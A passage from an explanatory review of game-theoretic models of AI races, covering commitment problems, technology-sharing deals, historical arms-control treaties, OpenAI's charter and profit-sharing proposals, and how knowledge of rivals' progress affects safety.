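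An agreement is also harder to sustain when there is a rival outside it, because a country that limits its AI to reassure one competitor becomes weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's model with three states, this can make war the better choice even when every state knows everything about the others. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would therefore be more fragile if a third were close behind.

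States also can't hand back what their researchers know. Chadefaux replies that knowledge and morale matter mainly when combined with material resources, which states can count and limit. This is true of AI as long as the best methods need large numbers of chips. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a fixed cap on hardware would slow the shift in power without stopping it.

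### Small concessions and sudden jumps

A concession that makes the recipient stronger may lead to further demands. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. In each period, one state proposes a new division and the other accepts it or fights. The division they settle on determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. Fearon shows that the second state accepts the demands, rather than fighting at once before it becomes weaker, provided that power changes smoothly with territory and the proposer can make each demand small enough.

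Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and that a war would do the responding state damage equal to a fifth of the whole territory's value. Both states value a payoff next period at nine tenths of the same payoff now. The proposer can then take 2% of the whole territory each period, because each loss is just too small to justify a war. If the states start with equal shares, the responding state will lose all its territory in 25 periods without a war.

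Whether the demands ever stop depends on how much power a state gains from territory. Suppose a war would do the responding state damage worth only a twentieth of the total.

- **If each extra percentage point of territory adds half a point to a state's chance of winning**, the states reach a stable division in which the proposer has 60%, almost regardless of where they started.
- **If each extra percentage point adds two points**, small advantages grow. The proposer ends up with everything if it starts with more than 45%, and with almost nothing if it starts with less.

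AI would resemble the second case if capable systems sped up the research that produces better ones. Rivals could then keep the peace by repeatedly adjusting their agreement to reflect their current strength, and one side could still end up dominating. Restricting the use of AI to automate AI research might prevent this, because a small lead would no longer produce a larger one.

Power can also shift suddenly, as with the mountain pass that Powell discusses. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. A rising state can't give up part of a bomb, so any concession may be either too small to satisfy its rival or so large that it leaves the rising state at the rival's mercy. If automated research would cause a similar jump in power, a cap on AI would have to be set well below the point where the jump occurs, and nobody knows exactly where that point is.

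Cheating becomes more valuable as the cap falls. If two countries openly ran ten million advanced chips each, a secret project with 100,000 would add 1% to the cheater's total. If both had dismantled their chips, the same project might put the cheater far ahead.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

The leader could also reward a laggard, a developer that is behind, for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the reward is technology. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't making bombs.

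In the model, two states build up knowledge about AI. A state that pays for research in a given period may make a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery that extends the frontier could be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing and never cooperate again.

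The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge for free. Both benefit from fewer accidents, because only the leader does research and it tests its designs before sharing them.

The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, which is a problem for the seemingly simpler option of paying the laggard in money. Suppose a laggard would give up racing if it were four discoveries behind.

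1. At a gap of four, the leader stops paying, because the laggard is no longer a threat.
2. At a gap of three, the laggard can see that the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance.
3. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at a gap of three. The same reasoning then applies at a gap of two, and so on back to the start.

A single large payment doesn't help either, because the laggard can take the money and still race. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. That threat gives the leader a continuing reason to share.

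Payments are sometimes useful. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect to receive money for a long time, and in some cases only a payment works. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

### Why the gap matters

The laggard will accept the deal only if it is far enough behind to have little hope of winning. The leader will offer it only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, or if the laggard's research would cause accidents serious enough to be worth preventing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the gap between the two developers satisfies both sides' conditions at only one size.

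| Laggard is behind by | Laggard's preference | Leader's preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One discovery** | Race | Share | Race |
| **Two discoveries** | Accept the deal | Share | Deal |
| **Three or more** | Accept the deal | Stop sharing | Race |

In this example, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. A leader working alone would therefore take 25 periods on average to finish. The loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. If that loss is only 1, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to make concessions. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier here, whereas in Gan's model a larger prize makes developers race harder.

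The pattern also depends on how useful ordinary discoveries are. If they bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without a deal. If they are valuable enough, both sides insist on doing research and race however large the gap between them.

Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can't check on the other. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to hand one over on a fixed timetable. For some values of the model's inputs, a deal can hold in either version. But with the timetable, a leader that has been unlucky may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

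The deal still leaves part of the commitment problem unsolved. It lasts only until the leader reaches transformative AI, and nothing then obliges the leader to treat the laggard well. The laggard accepts because it would probably have lost anyway. A state that expected a rival's victory to destroy it would give up only if it were much further behind, and by then the leader might see no reason to share.

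### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to permanently dividing states with the bomb from those without it. They signed after the superpowers added a commitment to share civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years, so they were close enough to having one to be worth persuading.

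About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have built them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty explains, because many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that civilian nuclear assistance made recipients more likely to seek a bomb, but one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

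Unlike AI developers, the other countries weren't giving up a chance to be first, because the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made the offer. The parties could also tell nuclear power from weapons work, with some success, by inspecting the fuel. Telling harmless AI research from research that leads to transformative AI would be harder, since the same general methods may serve both.

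### When a laggard takes the gamble

Without an agreement, a laggard may deploy a technology before it knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when this happens. Two states learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 to both sides, and losing −e, where e is again enmity.

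Suppose the two states are level and both plan to wait for full mastery. Each has an even chance of losing, so waiting is worth −e/2. One of them considers deploying the weaker version now. Let d be the chance that this causes a disaster and L the chance that it ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. Deploying is worth −d − (1 − L)e/2, which is better than waiting if

eL > 2d.

With a 1% risk of disaster and an enmity of 0.5, a state should deploy if L is above 4%. With an enmity of 0.1, L would have to be above 20%.

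A laggard knows less, so it runs a greater risk of disaster to achieve the same performance. It takes that risk only if eL is above a second, higher threshold. The model therefore gives three outcomes when the careful version is safe enough and the rushed one is moderately dangerous:

| Enmity multiplied by the chance of ending the race (eL) | What the laggard does | Effect if the laggard catches up |
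|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Waits for full mastery, as the leader does | None |
| **Intermediate** | Waits until it has caught up | The danger rises |
| **High** | Deploys before it understands the technology | The danger falls |

The most dangerous laggard is hostile and reasonably capable. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up, but Russia might. A hostile state too far behind to have a chance would also wait.

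A sharing deal may be most valuable with a laggard of this kind, since it is close enough to threaten the leader and would otherwise gamble. But Stafford and colleagues are cautious about helping laggards. They think reducing enmity, or discouraging both sides from deploying the technology, may be better than manipulating the gap between leader and laggard.

They also find, as Fudenberg and Koh did, that a safety improvement can backfire. With an enmity of 0.3, both states in their example deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both choose the more careful version. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. An agreement that covered safety findings but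 not deployment could have this effect, especially between states that weren't very hostile and would otherwise have held back.

### Threatening a rival's project

States might keep to an agreement if they expected their rivals to stop them from breaking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state would expect to gain nothing by trying to dominate the others through AI, because they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. The declining side wouldn't need to trust the rising side's promises, because it could act while it was still strong enough.

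The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments negotiate a deal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but it believes a delay would let the world prepare. The deal relies partly on a threat, since a country that broke away would expect to lose its computing power.

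Losing a project is a much milder punishment than nuclear war, so it has to be far more certain to deter a state. Suppose a state would gain 9 if it broke the agreement successfully, but lose only 1 if its rivals stopped it, because it could rebuild. The threat would deter the state only if it thought its rivals had at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If it would lose 9 instead of 1, a 50% chance would be enough.

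The threat must also be credible. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 10 units of harm. Sabotage would prevent this 70% of the time, but retaliation would do the state 4 units of harm. The state should sabotage a project only if it is at least 57% sure that the project is an attempt to break away. A large commercial AI project may look much the same, so a state might hesitate too long or attack a harmless project.

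Shifting power could also weaken this threat. If the leader used its better technology to protect its project, and sabotage then worked only 30% of the time, attacking would never be worthwhile in this example, so the leader would have no attack to fear. Its rivals would foresee this and might attack early, starting the preventive war that the threat was meant to avoid.

Critics of *AI 2040* concentrate on the institutions behind the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. If two governments saw the same suspicious training run and disagreed about what it meant, threats wouldn't settle which of them was right. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the two sides would still have to trust declarations, inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes.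 The plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power, but by its own assessment many of the necessary checking systems don't exist yet. Friedman also thinks the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem.

### What makes arms control rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but they can also reveal a state's weaknesses and what an enemy should attack. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

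Their explanation differs from the commitment problem. In theory, two states whose relative power never changed could still fail to agree, because the inspections themselves would make one of them vulnerable. The four cases below involve inspection and shifting power to different degrees.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none" and had the industry to do it. Japan was also expanding its fleet quickly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller fleets for France and Italy. According to Chadefaux, the Americans destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

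The treaty is the best historical example of a rising power limiting its own growth. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the parties could see most violations coming without intrusive inspections. But the limit pushed the navies to race to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not cap, until a further agreement in London in 1930.

Domestic politics and Japan's ambitions, more than secret cheating, ended the arrangement. Japan stopped supporting limits that froze a balance of power it wanted to change. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians saw a smaller fleet as a betrayal of their country's growing influence, and a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after he accepted the London limits. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

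### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support, the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

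The dispute over timing was a commitment problem. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its advantage before it knew whether the controls worked. Inspection made agreement even harder, because the Soviet government feared inspectors would spy.

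In their 2021 study of the plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that radical international control of a very dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Shifting power probably did the most to defeat the plan, though Stalin was unlikely to give up the bomb on any terms.

### Missiles, 1972

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two small defensive sites, which they reduced to one in 1974. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Limiting defences was a way to prevent a shift in power, because a country with effective defences could attack without fearing retaliation.

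These agreements avoided the inspection trade-off. Each side could use its existing satellites to count the other's missile silos and watch for large radars, so neither had to admit inspectors. The two countries were also roughly equal in strength, and neither expected the limits to leave it at the other's mercy. But the agreements limited only what the two sides could count, and warhead totals rose by thousands as both countries put several warheads on each missile.

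The defence treaty even survived a violation. In 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was breaking the rules with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences for the withdrawal. Easy verification and roughly equal power had held the treaty together for 30 years, and a shift in power allowed the stronger party to leave.

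### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but included no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the leak only in 1992. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times, so the cheating also endangered the Soviet Union itself.

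This agreement failed because of poor verification rather than a shift in power. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and no American build-up was about to leave the Soviet Union behind. Soviet leaders could cheat because a weapons laboratory looks much like one that makes vaccines, and nobody had the right to look inside. The parties later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories.

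## What those who lose the race would keep

A developer deciding whether to keep an agreement has to consider what it would lose if its rival cheated and won. Even a slight suspicion of cheating may make it race if losing would ruin it, but it can tolerate much more doubt if it would still have most of what it values.

### Five factors and four payoffs

Askell and colleagues set out five aims, each corresponding to a factor that makes cooperation more likely. One factor is trust, and the other four each concern one payoff in the game.

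Some of these payoffs depend on what the loser keeps. The table uses the earlier model in which two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence. The numbers are invented: a safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and both developers get 0 if neither builds. The danger is 20%.

| Factor | What it concerns | If losing is worth −1 | If losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
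| **High trust** | The chance that the rival holds back | – | – |
| **Shared upside** | Payoff if both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| **Low advantage** | Payoff if only the developer builds (T) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Shared downside** | Payoff if both build (P) | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| **Low exposure** | Payoff if only the rival builds (S) | −2.6 | −1.4 |

Improving the outcome for the loser helps a developer most when it holds back and its rival builds, because it is then sure to lose the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected benefit is half as large. This benefit makes mutual racing less bad and so weakens the case for restraint, but the reduced exposure from holding back alone has a larger effect.

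Askell and colleagues treat enmity as a kind of exposure, since it makes losing to a particular rival worse. They also point out that trust and payoffs affect each other. A developer with less to fear from being cheated is more likely to hold back, which gives a rival that knows this more reason to trust it, and distrust can spread in the same way.

### How much doubt a developer can tolerate

In the example, the developer loses 1 by building if its rival holds back. If the rival builds, the developer gains 0.8 by building too when losing the race is worth −1, but only 0.2 when losing is worth 0.5. The developer should hold back as long as the expected loss from building when the rival holds back is greater than the expected gain from building when the rival builds. If the rival builds with probability b, then 1 − b must be greater than 0.8b when losing is worth −1, and greater than 0.2b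 when losing is worth 0.5.

| Value of losing | Highest tolerable chance that the rival builds, at a danger of 20% | The same, at a danger of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 56% | 19% |
| **0** | 71% | 31% |
| **0.5** | 83% | 48% |
| **0.9** | 96% | 82% |

In every row, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium only if the danger is at least 10%, because that threshold doesn't depend on the value of losing. At a danger of 5%, a developer would gain by breaking away even if losing were worth 0.9. Shared value makes restraint less fragile, but only where the danger is already high enough for restraint to be possible.

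Developers may not even want an agreement if losing the race still leaves them with enough. If losing is worth 0.5 and the danger is below about 7.7%, both developers prefer a race to mutual restraint. This is a deadlock, and everyone else would still be exposed to the danger.

The threshold does move if the loser's share comes out of the winner's gains, because the prize for breaking away is then smaller. Suppose losing is initially worth 0.

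| Arrangement | Lowest danger at which mutual restraint is an equilibrium | Highest tolerable chance that the rival builds, at a danger of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **The winner keeps everything** | 10% | 71% |
| **The loser gets 0.25 at no cost to the winner** | 10% | 77% |
| **The winner gives 0.25 to the public** | 7.7% | 80% |
| **The winner gives 0.25 to the loser** | 7.7% | 86% |

Giving part of the winnings to the public has a larger effect here than improving second place by the same amount without taking anything from the winner. Paying the rival has the largest effect.

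### Launching at a loss

Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a company might release a system it considers worse than nothing, if it thinks a rival's system would be worse still. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of this situation. Two developers can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so becomes the leader and the other the follower. The model has five quantities:

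- V is the value of a safe AGI, which tends to grow as the technology improves.
- S is now the follower's share of that value, not the sucker's payoff.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each developer.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.

The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. A catastrophe costs them both the same, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better than following if

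V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

Leading is better than no deployment at all only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

When V is above the first threshold but below the second, a developer would rather launch at an expected loss than let its rival launch. Tan calls this range the suicide region, the term that the Lowy Institute's article also used. If I is 1, D is 2 and π is 50%, the thresholds are as follows:

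| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Leading breaks even at | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| **10%** | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| **30%** | 5 | 5.7 | 5 to 5.7 |
| **40%** | 10 | 6.7 | None |

When the follower's share is 10% and an AGI is worth 3, the leader expects to lose 0.65 and the follower 0.85. Each developer therefore launches to avoid coming second, although neither would lose anything if both waited.

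The region disappears once the follower's share reaches (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is one third in this example. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10 instead of 2, the required share would be about 45%. The required share never exceeds half, however large the loss.

An equal split, however, lets the follower get as much as the leader without paying to deploy, so each developer would rather wait for the other to go first, even with a safe system. Tan accepts some of this delay because the world can recover from a late AGI but perhaps not from an early one.

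Tan assumes that without an agreement the follower would get almost nothing. Whether this holds for the United States and China depends partly on whether a nuclear-armed country could remain secure after its rival won the race, as Fearon expects it could.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

The cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect the first threshold, but a higher cost raises the second. Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe won't deter developers from racing and will enlarge the suicide region. For the same reason, he doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

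This conclusion depends on each developer assuming that its rival will launch. On this point, Tan contrasts his model of a race already under way with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study a choice that countries make before the race begins.

If the developers can still wait together, the suicide region is a stag hunt. A larger region then seems better, because restraint can be an equilibrium at higher values of AGI (V). With a follower's share of 10%, a developer that trusted its rival to wait would also wait as long as V was below 4.4. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 13.3.

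The larger the follower's share, the less developers need to trust each other in order to wait. Suppose AGI is worth 3 and, if both developers try to launch, each has an even chance of being first. With no share for the follower, a developer should wait as long as it thinks its rival is less than 67% likely to launch. With a 10% share, the limit rises to 87%. A limited disaster could therefore help if it convinced each developer that the other had become more cautious.

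### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

Developers may disagree about whose system is safer. A developer that considers its own system safer than its rival's has an extra reason to launch, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". He thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing in this way.

Suppose a developer believes its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30%. If the follower gets no share, the developer will launch once AGI is worth 1.2, instead of 2. If the loss from a catastrophe is 5 instead of 2, it will launch whatever AGI is worth. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the quickest to launch.

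Sharing the gains is a poor remedy for this. In the example where both systems were equally safe, giving the follower 40% of the value eliminated the suicide region. If each developer thinks its own system is safer by the same margin as before, the region returns and runs from 3.3 to 6.7. Eliminating it again would require giving the follower about 54% of the value, more than the leader would get. A developer that fears its rival's system needs evidence that the system is safe, which a share of the profits doesn't provide.

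### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The assistance clause in OpenAI's charter takes effect before anyone has won. OpenAI says a typical trigger would be a rival project with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The two sides would settle the details case by case.

OpenAI's promise could reduce the danger in two ways. If OpenAI stopped competing, the leader would have one fewer rival and more time for safety work. OpenAI might also negotiate a share of the benefits in return for its help. But the charter doesn't guarantee one, and the prospect of OpenAI's help could encourage other developers to rush to get close first.

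OpenAI also has a lot of room to avoid acting on it. In a tight race where each developer thinks it is the safest, OpenAI could easily decide that no rival meets the charter's conditions.

The clause seems to remain in force, though OpenAI gives it less prominence than it once did. It survived the company's restructuring in October 2025 along with the rest of the charter, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. By then, OpenAI's chief executive had published five newer principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and OpenAI's public policy agenda described them as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). A comparison by the Vietnamese website index.vn, *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, found no mention in them of stepping aside for a rival. Under the fifth principle,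 adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, would be the obvious body to enforce the promise. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. Those nine would have to tell investors that the company would help a competitor win. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the restructuring agreement and could press the directors to act, but would first have to decide whether a rival was close to AGI and safe enough to deserve help.

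### Promises that changed before anyone won

OpenAI has already renegotiated two other arrangements that would have limited who profited from its success. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI capped its return at 100 times the investment. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that in late 2024 new investors provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without caps. The October 2025 restructuring removed the limit, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

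The Foundation received about a quarter of the new company's shares. Whether this is better for the public than a cap depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If an investment grew fiftyfold, a 100-fold cap would leave nothing for the public, while a quarter share would still be worth something. If it grew a thousandfold, the cap would leave the public 90% and the quarter share only 25%. The cap would therefore have left the public more in the case that worries people about the race, where one company wins an enormous prize.

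Under the second arrangement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who traced the clause's history, reported that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. In both cases, the companies and their investors could revise the terms well before anyone won the race. A promise to share the gains is therefore safer if the people it is meant to benefit have to agree to any change.

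### Sharing the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good. Tan adapts the idea to a race between countries, with a treaty that guarantees the follower a share.

A payment to either the public or the follower makes winning less valuable. A payment to the follower also helps the company that comes second, while a payment to the public may do little for it. This difference is smaller for a government, because its own citizens would be among the public that benefits.

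A company could sign a Windfall Clause as a contract, and courts could enforce it as long as the company still had to obey them. The contract would have to give someone the right to sue. It would also have to cover gains other than profit, because a company that used its AI to gain political influence might report little income. A treaty between states would still face the commitment problem.

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic about sharing. He argues that AI could create so much wealth that every major group could be far better off, so fighting over the shares would make little sense. He calls this future "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

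The argument relies on extra wealth mattering less to people who are already rich. Suppose two equally wealthy sides value every doubling of their wealth equally. They can split the gains from AI, or one can try to take everything. If it fails, it keeps only its present wealth. If AI doubles their combined wealth, sharing gives each side one doubling and taking everything gives the winner two. A side should gamble if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If AI multiplies their wealth a thousandfold, sharing gives each side about ten doublings and taking everything gives the winner about eleven. The gamble is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 91%.

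This is a good reason for rivals to agree before the race is decided. It gives the losers less protection afterwards, because a winner that can safely take everything still gains the last doubling by doing so. It also doesn't apply to power in the same way, because two countries can both become a thousand times richer but can't both be militarily dominant.

### A broker between rivals

Tan's remedies need an authority that can impose them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in which a broker would arrange deals between developers to share computing power, data and some research. The broker would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research.

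Suppose two companies are each worth 100 and a deal would increase their combined value by 20. It would cost them 24 to negotiate the deal themselves, because they would have to find research they could safely exchange, agree on who owned the results and check that neither cheated. If a broker can arrange the deal for a fee of 4, each company gains 8.

After their first deal, the companies could bypass the broker and save 2 each, but the broker would then exclude them from future deals. A company that expected one deal per period and valued each period at nine tenths of the one before would lose 72 if excluded. It would therefore keep using the broker unless it expected to win the race before it needed another deal.

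The deals also speed up development, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra damage society can expect as a result. This may make the fee unaffordable. Suppose safety research reduces the chance of an unsafe system by about a tenth each year, deployment is five years away, and the companies' AI grows in value by 30% a year. By Kapelko's formula, the fee would exceed the companies' entire gain if a catastrophe would do more damage than about five times the value of either company. A worldwide catastrophe would probably do much more. The broker could charge less, but then the fee would not cover the harm.

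The research must also improve safety without making AI much more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of it helps capabilities, arranging more deals can't fix the problem. In the stricter version of his model, even a small boost to capabilities makes the deals harmful once there are very many of them. He also accepts that government projects could ignore the broker. American and Chinese developers could rarely use it, because export controls already prevent most of the deals it would arrange.

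Even if the broker worked, it wouldn't give the loser more. Tan's formulas don't support Kapelko's claim that the leader's advantage would disappear once AGI was almost certain to be safe. If a perfectly safe AGI is worth 10, deployment costs 1 and the follower has no share, the leader gets 9 and the follower gets nothing. The broker could make a victory safer for everyone, but developers would still have the same reason to compete.

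### Value that the loser already holds

Developers can avoid relying on the winner's promises by handing over something of value before the race is decided. Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, owns 27% of OpenAI. If OpenAI won, Microsoft would share in the profits without having to negotiate for them. But its shares would depend on a legal system that OpenAI had to obey.

Tan suggests that developers pay a deposit to an independent custodian before they deploy AGI, and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. The custodian would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to collect anything from a victorious company. But Tan calculates that in a winner-take-all race the deposit should be twice what each developer would lose in a catastrophe, and he admits that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global. A smaller deposit would discourage some reckless launches,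 though a developer might be willing to forfeit it for total victory.

Another approach is to limit how much power anyone can win. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could leave courts and other governments able to enforce the winner's promises. It would have to bind every developer before any became strong enough to refuse.

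## Whether rivals can see each other's progress

An agreement between developers works better if each can check that the others are keeping to it. But researchers' models lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous when developers know how capable they are, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

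### Knowing how strong a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score (skill minus safety level) wins. Suppose two developers know each other's skill, and the more skilled one leads by Δ.

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To beat it, the other developer would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second developer, because its AI would work safely with that probability. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity.
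3. Losing is at least as good as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving its rival a reason to undercut it, so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead takes 80% of full precautions, but one that is only 0.1 ahead takes 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. So when two developers discover that they are almost level, the winner takes hardly any precautions.

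If each developer knows only its own skill, the less skilled ones take the risks, as described earlier. With two developers and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster, where a larger µ again means that skill matters more:

| What each developer knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's skill** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Only its own skill** | 56% | 19% | 3% |
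| **Everyone's skill** | 42% | 23% | 10% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more developers know about each other, but the paper's results are less simple. Once developers know their own skill, learning their rivals' can make the race safer, as in the first column. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which methods would work. Companies that sell competing models and compare them on public tests know at least something about each other's progress.

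The result also depends on the assumption that whoever has the highest score always wins. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker state can win too. A quantity called decisiveness measures how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50.

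Learning a rival's strength then has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of everyone's strength is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small advantage almost settles who finishes first.

Secrecy can also make a state race against a rival that poses no threat. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States put speed ahead of safety when it built the atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

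### Seeing whether a rival keeps its word

Developers in both of these models choose their safety level once, so they can't adjust it when they learn what a rival is doing. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, pointed out that a real laboratory can change course. If its leaders came to believe their work was dangerous, they might invest much more in safety, so knowing their own progress could make them more careful.

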